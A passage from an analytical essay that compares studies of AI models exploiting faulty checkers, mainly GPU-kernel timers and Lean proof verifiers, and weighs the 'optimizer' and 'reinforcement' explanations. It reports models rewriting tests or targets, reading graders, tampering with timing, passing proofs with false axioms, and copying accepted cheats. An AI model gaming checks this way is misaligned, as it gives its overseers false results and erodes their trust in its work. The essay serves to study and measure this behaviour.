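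The record could influence agents by showing that cheating was acceptable or by showing how to do it, and both seem to matter. When agents also saw a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

Cheating sometimes carried over to new problems. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70 per cent of second problems in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on one problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next.

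These results suggest another reason why attempts are not independent when a search puts earlier successes into later prompts. But Vaid used only tasks with no honest way to pass, so the experiments don't show how far a cheat would spread among agents that could succeed without cheating.

### The rates compared

The table groups the main counts by denominator. Some rows include reward hacks or ordinary mistakes that a weak checker accepted, as well as exploits.

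| Case | What the rate counts | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Attempts, runs or agents** | | |
| SOL-ExecBench | Flagged submissions | 14.5% |
| AMD contests, before and after KernelGuard | Hacked submissions | 3.45%, then 0.37% |
| o3 on RE-Bench | Runs with reward hacking | 30.4% (39 of 128) |
| o3 on HCAST | Runs with reward hacking | 0.7% (8 of 1,087) |
| GPT-5 on METR's tasks, cited by Gabor and colleagues | Runs with reward hacking | 2.3% (18 of 789) |
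| *EvilGenie*, clear problems | Runs with reward hacking | 1.1% (5 of 435) |
| *EvilGenie*, ambiguous problems | Runs with reward hacking | 33% (9 of 27) |
| GSO | Attempts with reward hacking | About 30% |
| GSO, full requirements met | Attempts that succeeded by hacking | 1–5% |
| *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, KernelBench | Runs with a public gain only | 73.8% |
| *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, ALE-Bench | Runs with a public gain only | 46.8% |
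| Vaid, working alone | Agents that cheated | 7% |
| Vaid, after seeing an accepted cheat | Agents that cheated | 94% |
| **Accepted outputs** | | |
| LongCat-Flash-Prover, faulty reward | Accepted proofs that failed a stricter check | 71% (713 of 999) |
| LongCat-Flash-Prover, repaired reward | Same, under the old harness | 29% (203 of 702) |
| Zhang, weak tests | Rewarded programs that failed the larger test set | 14.5–15.2% |
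| **Tasks, best results or published results** | | |
| CUDA-L1 | Final programs that exploited the timer | 32.8% (82 of 250) |
| KernelBench-Verified | Suspicious winners left after stricter tests | 0.9% (4 of 453) |
| AlphaEvolve | Problems with a reported evaluator exploit | 4.5% (3 of 67) |
| Command-line benchmarks | Tasks exploitable by models told to cheat | 16% (323 of 1,968) |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 with tree search | Solved PutnamBench problems whose proof used `sorry` | 43% (19 of 44) |
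| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, original release | Published miniF2F proofs | 0.23% (1 of 439) |
| *ProofGate* | Published proofs with `sorry` or unexpected axioms | 0% (0 of 635) |

Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer has no row because the company published no usable count. The Lean soundness bugs have none because nobody reported how many attempts it took to find them.

Several studies can test the prediction about harder tasks, but most count attempts, and the prediction is about accepted outputs. Stroebl and colleagues provide the clearest support. Most of the wrong outputs accepted in their study were ordinary mistakes. The prediction for impossible tasks is true by definition, so Vaid's results cannot test it.

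The data on longer searches are also suggestive. Stroebl and colleagues confirm the predicted rise across tasks for a yes-or-no checker. The Weco AI results also suggest a rise for graded checkers, but they combine exploits with gains that failed to transfer, and Weco AI doesn't report how the share of false gains among all public gains changed.

None of these studies can properly test the prediction about graded scores. That would require running the same search with a graded checker and with a yes-or-no checker, then comparing the number of exploits in the results. The lookup-table compiler is a single example of a graded search that selected an exploit over a legitimate solution. By contrast, GSO's speed requirement reduced the number of successful hacks, because most were too slow to meet it.

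The prediction about training has the most direct tests, but their results conflict. Exploits came to dominate LongCat's training within about 20 steps of the sudden rise in its pass rate, and they increased after reinforcement learning on Thaman's benchmark. But in Zhang's experiment, the share of false acceptances barely changed.

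## What the cases share and why the rates differ

Every documented exploit passed a test that covered only part of the task. GPU timers missed some of the work, DeepSeek's harness checked Lean's messages but not whether the theorem existed, and AlphaEvolve's evaluators tested finitely many points. Yet exploits made up 71 per cent of accepted proofs in one LongCat run, while the large DeepSeek prover's PutnamBench solutions contained none. Five differences between the cases might explain the gap.

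| Case | What the exploit required | Score | Honest success | Trained against this checker? | Knowledge of the grading | Exploits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LongCat, faulty reward | One extra line | Yes-or-no | Possible on about half the problems | Yes | Saw Lean's messages | Frequent |
| CUDA-L1 | A second GPU stream | Graded | Common, with modest speedups | Yes | Saw earlier scores | Frequent |
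| o3 on RE-Bench | Reading or copying from the grader | Graded | Hard | Unknown | Could usually read the grader | Frequent |
| o3 on HCAST | Guessing at a hidden grader | Mixed | Varied | Unknown | Usually could not read it | Rare |
| AlphaEvolve | Gaps between test points, or rounding | Graded | Unknown for some problems | No | Saw scores | Reported on 3 of 67 problems |
| DeepSeek's small prover, PutnamBench | Two unusual steps together | Yes-or-no | Very hard | Yes | No sign of any | Frequent among its few solutions |
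| DeepSeek's large prover, PutnamBench | The same two steps | Yes-or-no | Very hard | Yes | No sign of any | None found |
| Bugs in Lean's proof kernel | Specially built definitions | Yes-or-no | Impossible when the goal is `False` | Unknown | Mostly aimed at the checker | No rate available |

### Which differences matter most

The rates most closely follow how easy an exploit is to reach, if ease is judged by what the exploit requires and not by how often it happened. A LongCat proof needed only one false axiom. Exploits of Lean's proof kernel are at the other extreme. One example in Lean Kernel Arena is about 5,300 lines long in exported form and depends on deliberately matched hashes.

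Training can reinforce an exploit only after the prover has produced it. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning generated 8,192 proofs per round, so an exploit that occurs once in a thousand attempts would appear about eight times in the first round and start earning reward immediately. An exploit that occurs once in a million attempts would take about 122 rounds to appear, and one that occurs once in a billion would take about 122,000.

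LongCat's checker was yes-or-no and had the highest exploit rate among accepted outputs, so graded scores do not distinguish the cases where exploits were frequent from those where they were rare. Grading probably matters more when a fault is hard to reach, because it can reward partial progress toward the exploit.

Difficulty explains part of the pattern. DeepSeek's provers had one known exploit among 439 miniF2F solutions, and the small one did much worse on the harder PutnamBench. But LongCat's retrained model validly proved almost half of a set of problems on which the earlier run had mostly cheated, and the large DeepSeek prover had no accepted exploit for the PutnamBench problems it failed. When a problem is too hard for the model to prove validly, only an exploit can pass, but the model still has to find one.

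Training against a faulty checker makes an exploit more frequent if the model already produces it occasionally, but such training neither guarantees exploits nor is necessary for them. Both DeepSeek provers learned from the same checker's verdicts, and only the small one is known to have learned the exploit. AlphaEvolve exploited its evaluators although nobody had trained its language model on them.

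A model that knows how it is graded can find an exploit without hitting on it by chance, and o3's search of the call stack is the clearest example. A model can also know that a checker will grade it and trust the checker. One model, whose reasoning was quoted in the Zulip Chat Archive in May 2025, had to prove a theorem it believed false and concluded that Lean would not be able to prove it. A participant asked what a later model would do if it knew a way to fool Lean.

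Exploits therefore seem to become frequent only when the trick is short enough to occur by chance and selection or training then spreads it, or when the model understands the grader well enough to write a longer trick. This pattern comes from a handful of cases that differ in several ways at once, and nobody has varied the five points separately.

### The view that every gap gets exploited

One reading of the record, the optimizer view, is that any optimizer will exploit every gap available to it, so low rates mean that the search was weak or that nobody detected the exploits. After the DeepSeek case, GasStationManager (2025) argued in *A more robust RL pipeline?* that if a proof checker has a flaw, "with sufficient exploration the models will find it". Developers would then have to keep fixing flaws as models found new ones.

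Jason Rute doubted that there would always be another bug to find. A checker can consist of a small amount of heavily inspected code. Other programs can recheck its results, which can also be translated periodically into the logic of another proof assistant. Rute expected that, with good standards, only something as ingenious as a true proof-kernel bug would get through. Models helped find several such bugs in 2026, which supports GasStationManager's claim that checkers will have faults but does not establish that provers reach them in ordinary training.

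A controlled experiment is harder to reconcile with the optimizer view. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in which they had to combine a set of numbers, using each once, to reach a target. The model received the problem in one file and the test in another, and it could rewrite both. It could therefore change the target to something easy or make the test always return "true". The researchers rewarded any output that passed the test, but could calculate exactly whether the model had solved the original puzzle.

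Only two of eight small models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, while the other six got better at the puzzle. Poor detection can't explain this, because the researchers knew the true answer every time and the exploit was an edit to a file the model had in front of it. Under the optimizer view, the explanation could be that the models were small and the training short. Testing that view requires an estimate of how much search it should take to find a given fault, since otherwise any low rate can be attributed to weak search.

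### The view that networks learn what training reinforced

The other reading, the reinforcement view, is that a trained network does what earned reward in the past, so it never learns an exploit it never tried. The argument draws on *Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay by Alex Turner (TurnTrout).

Turner describes reward as a signal that changes a network, not necessarily a goal the network adopts. Suppose a robot receives reward when it puts trash in a bin. Each reward strengthens the routines that led to it, such as recognizing trash and picking it up. The robot may later work out that a button delivers the reward, but its training hasn't given it a habit of pressing buttons. It may even have a reason not to press the button, since doing so would change its habits and lead it to bin less trash.

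Reinforcement learning provably finds the policy with the highest reward under certain conditions, but Turner points out that these conditions fail in practice because no real agent tries everything. Selecting agents for a result also does not imply that they will want it. For example, evolution selected animals for genetic fitness, but animals do not pursue genetic fitness as such.

Applying this to faulty checkers extends the essay. In a later reply to readers who thought reward hacking had refuted it, Turner says the essay was about systems that pursue the reward signal for its own sake. A model that hardcodes the answers to unit tests has instead found an unintended solution, and Turner agrees that leading models often do this. The reply cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude modified its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials, although the function was plainly broken.

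Turner also made a testable prediction about systems trained with standard reinforcement learning, excluding those whose developers trained or told them to maximize reward. Turner expects that nobody will find one that tries to influence its reward signal and, more than 70 per cent of the time across varied tasks, chooses more reward without completing the task over completing the task without the reward. The agents that replaced timing functions in SOL-ExecBench did tamper with a signal, but their behaviour doesn't test the prediction because nobody offered them a choice between a good score and a fast program.

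*Countdown-Code* provides the best support for the reinforcement view. Khalifa and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini write about 16,000 sample solutions and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. Because the test could be fooled, about 1.2 per cent of those kept (fewer than 200) were cheats. They used these samples to train the models that had resisted cheating, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B now cheated on 96 per cent of problems. Llama 3.1 8B still hardly ever cheated, and two smaller models stayed below 20 per cent.

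The two models also cheated in different ways. Qwen2.5-7B nearly always disabled the test, which was one of o4-mini's methods. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat without any samples, changed the target and left the test alone. Both methods were available to both models, but each model repeated the one that had worked in its own training.

### Where the reinforcement view falls short

Many of the searches that produced exploits do not depend on what a network has learned to do. AlphaEvolve's loop keeps the highest-scoring program regardless of any goal the language model may have. Turner's essay covers only methods that adjust the probabilities of actions the model has taken. A footnote suggests that the key factor is how much of the system's computation at run time is search. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern argued that reward is the target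 for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms.

This objection is convincing for search loops that rank outputs by score, but less so for expert iteration of the kind DeepSeek used, where a prover trains on its own accepted proofs and so cannot learn from a proof it has never written. *Two notions of a goal* offers a useful compromise. It distinguishes the states an agent pursues from the measure that determines which states it learns to pursue, and treats reward as the measure. A faulty checker can likewise determine which proofs are kept even if no model has the goal of fooling it.

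The claim that a system won't learn exploits it never tries is also weaker for a language model than for Turner's robot. A language model is trained on text about graders, bugs and cheating before reinforcement learning begins, so it may try an exploit without ever having been rewarded for it. Turner concedes this and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, partly because training could strengthen thoughts about reward that the model already has.

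Training can also affect how models behave under graders they did not encounter in training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, in eight settings that included a coding problem with one wrong test and a sales job with an unreachable quota. In every pair, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored by unintended means more often, with increases ranging from 32 to 170 per cent. The average increase was 301 per cent in coding settings and 43 per cent in the others.

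The larger rise in coding settings fits the reinforcement view, because developers train these models heavily on code. But the researchers could not see the training data, so they could not tell whether the models had generalized from exploits that earned reward or had acquired a style of reasoning that makes exploits easier to find. Some earlier models were also too weak to get far enough in the more complicated settings to cheat.

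### What each view predicts for a stronger model

If the optimizer view is right, a much stronger model facing an unchanged checker will find faults that earlier models missed, and a larger share of its attempts will be exploits. With a graded checker, exploits should make up more of the top results. With a yes-or-no checker, they should appear mainly on problems the model still can't solve honestly, while better honest performance may hide the increase on other problems.

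On the reinforcement view, how often a model cheats should depend more on its training history than on its ability. A more capable model whose training rewarded no exploits should cheat no more than its predecessor, and perhaps less, since it can solve more problems honestly. But a model trained with graders it could exploit should also exploit new ones.

So far, comparisons on identical tasks support the reinforcement view. In Vaid's experiments, 96 per cent of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated when the record contained one accepted cheat, while no Claude Opus 5.5 agent did. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found the highest rates in Grok 4 and the lowest in two Claude models. Training probably explains gaps this large between leading models, since ability can hardly account for them, but developers seldom publish the data needed to confirm this.

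Tests that varied a model's reasoning effort give the optimizer view some support. In the same study, all six models tested this way cheated more often at high effort than at low effort. However, the error bars overlapped for three of them, and every model had at least one setting in which more effort reduced cheating. Both Claude models cheated at least as much with reasoning off as with it on.

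A better test would be to train two copies of a model identically, except that one copy's grader has a known fault, and then give both a checker neither has seen. The two LongCat runs came close to this, but the developers tested them only on problems from the training set. Even a clear result might not last, because a model that can read a checker's source code and reason about it could construct an exploit on its first attempt, without training ever having rewarded one.

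### Biases in the record

The measured rates include only exploits that someone detected, so they are too low by an unknown amount. Lean users found the DeepSeek exploits because the company had published two of them as examples of a skill, and outsiders found Sakana's because they could run its programs. A false speedup of 1.3× or an invalid proof of a true theorem gives people little reason to check.

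GasStationManager proposed catching some of them by planting false theorems among a prover's training problems. Any accepted proof of a false theorem reveals a fault. If a model produced an all-purpose exploit once in 10,000 attempts, 30,000 attempts at false theorems would expose it about 95 per cent of the time. The method works less well for exploits that work only in certain subjects. For instance, the 20 unprovable statements that Ammanamanchi and colleagues used did not expose the exploit that DeepSeek's small prover had learned.

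Rute also warned that a model may not seriously try to prove something blatantly false. GasStationManager worried that developers who discard every model caught this way might select for models that avoid the traps. Language models asked to read the proofs can also reject valid ones. GasStationManager showed DeepSeek's faulty miniF2F proof to o3 and Claude Opus 4, neither of which had access to Lean. Both noticed that `apply?` left a gap, but both also rejected a valid proof of another problem.

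Publicity, by contrast, makes exploits seem more common than they are, because a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture becomes news but thousands of routine proofs that pass an audit don't. In December 2025 Rute wrote, in a thread in the Zulip Chat Archive, that AI exploiting Lean's quirks to make a proof look believable had been "rare so far". Rute was giving an informed impression rather than a count, and the comment predates the soundness bugs of 2026.

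Combining the published rates would not correct for either bias, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, warns against it. The survey asks researchers to report what they counted, how many independent runs they did, whether the model could inspect the tests, how they decided what was an exploit, and whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole. Few of the studies described here report all of this. The survey also treats the jump from 0.6 to 13.9 per cent that Thaman reported as only suggestive, because the comparison is between two related models, DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, on one benchmark.

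Deliberate tests show which faults a model can reach, but they don't measure how often an ordinary search would reach them. Faults can also remain in a checker for years without anyone knowing whether a search has exploited them. Until August 2026, Lean's portable Linux releases used an old version of GMP, a library for arithmetic with very large numbers. According to Lean's release notes, versions that old contain bugs that can cause incorrect results in corner cases, but the notes contain no report of a proof that exploited one.

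### A bet on whether a false proof will fool experts

In September 2026 two specialists bet on whether an AI-written proof would get past both Lean's strictest official tool and its human experts. Max, who works in security and formal methods, bet that one would. Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms for the Mathlib Initiative, bet against it. Max wins if all of the following happen within a year of the announcement:

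- Someone posts or publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator.
- People discuss it on the Lean community's forum, for example because it claims a significant result, and at least two experienced Lean programmers spend some time examining it.
- Despite this attention, at least 48 hours pass before anyone discovers that the proof is flawed. The flaw may be a subtle mistake in the statement or the use of a subtle bug or vulnerability in Lean, broadly understood.

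The stake is $256, which the loser will pay to a charity of the winner's choice.

Max argues that companies have strong financial reasons to train models on theorem proving, and that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat. Max thinks human review will not reliably catch the cheating, because models are improving quickly and people are bad at spotting deliberately obscure code. Max also cites Rowhammer, an attack that corrupts a computer's memory by exploiting the physics of the chip, as a warning against assuming that anyone has listed every possible attack.

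Thomas shares most of these premises and expects more soundness bugs and cheating, but disagrees about detection. Lean lets experts examine a proof in many ways, and an exploit that fools the proof kernel is unlikely to look normal in all of them. For example, writing the malformed definition in the Collatz file as ordinary source code produces an error before the definition reaches the kernel. The commands that interfere with Lean's front end are also distinctive enough to search for. Comparator's exported file contains no executable code, so experts can safely load it into a fresh copy of Lean and study it.

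Thomas's case is strong for a short proof that people already suspect, but weaker for a long one. Thomas admits that a small exploit inside an enormous body of generated code would be a "completely different story". Thomas also admits to having said little about faulty statements, which may be Max's easiest way to win. Exploiting a subtle mistake in a definition requires no bug in Lean, and inspecting the proof kernel would not reveal the mistake.

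The terms make the outcome imperfect evidence about exploits. Max could win because of an unintentional gap in a specification, or because someone asked a model to deceive the experts. Thomas could win because a false proof attracted no attention, or because nobody found its flaw before the year ended.

Kumar's Collatz file passed comparator, and Gopinathan traced the bug three days later. But Max does not treat the file as a precedent, because everyone who reviewed it, including Claude, could tell it was a cheat. Max also says Kumar found the bug and used it "cheekily" to publicize a company whose product relies on a formally verified proof checker. If that is right, the file was a deliberate demonstration, not a case of a prover exploiting a bug after failing to find a proof.

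Max suspects a real case of that kind may already exist among the soundness bugs OpenAI reported, and has asked readers who know how the company found them to share what they know. Lean calls the work "AI adversarial testing", a phrase that leaves unclear what instructions the model had when it first encountered each bug. According to the August release notes, the OpenAI agent built its two exploits of the equality test after Daniel Selsam reported the problem, so it was probably working from a known bug. The original discoveries could still have come from a training run. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the instructions and the number of attempts behind each report, which would also allow the first estimate of how often a search finds a soundness bug.
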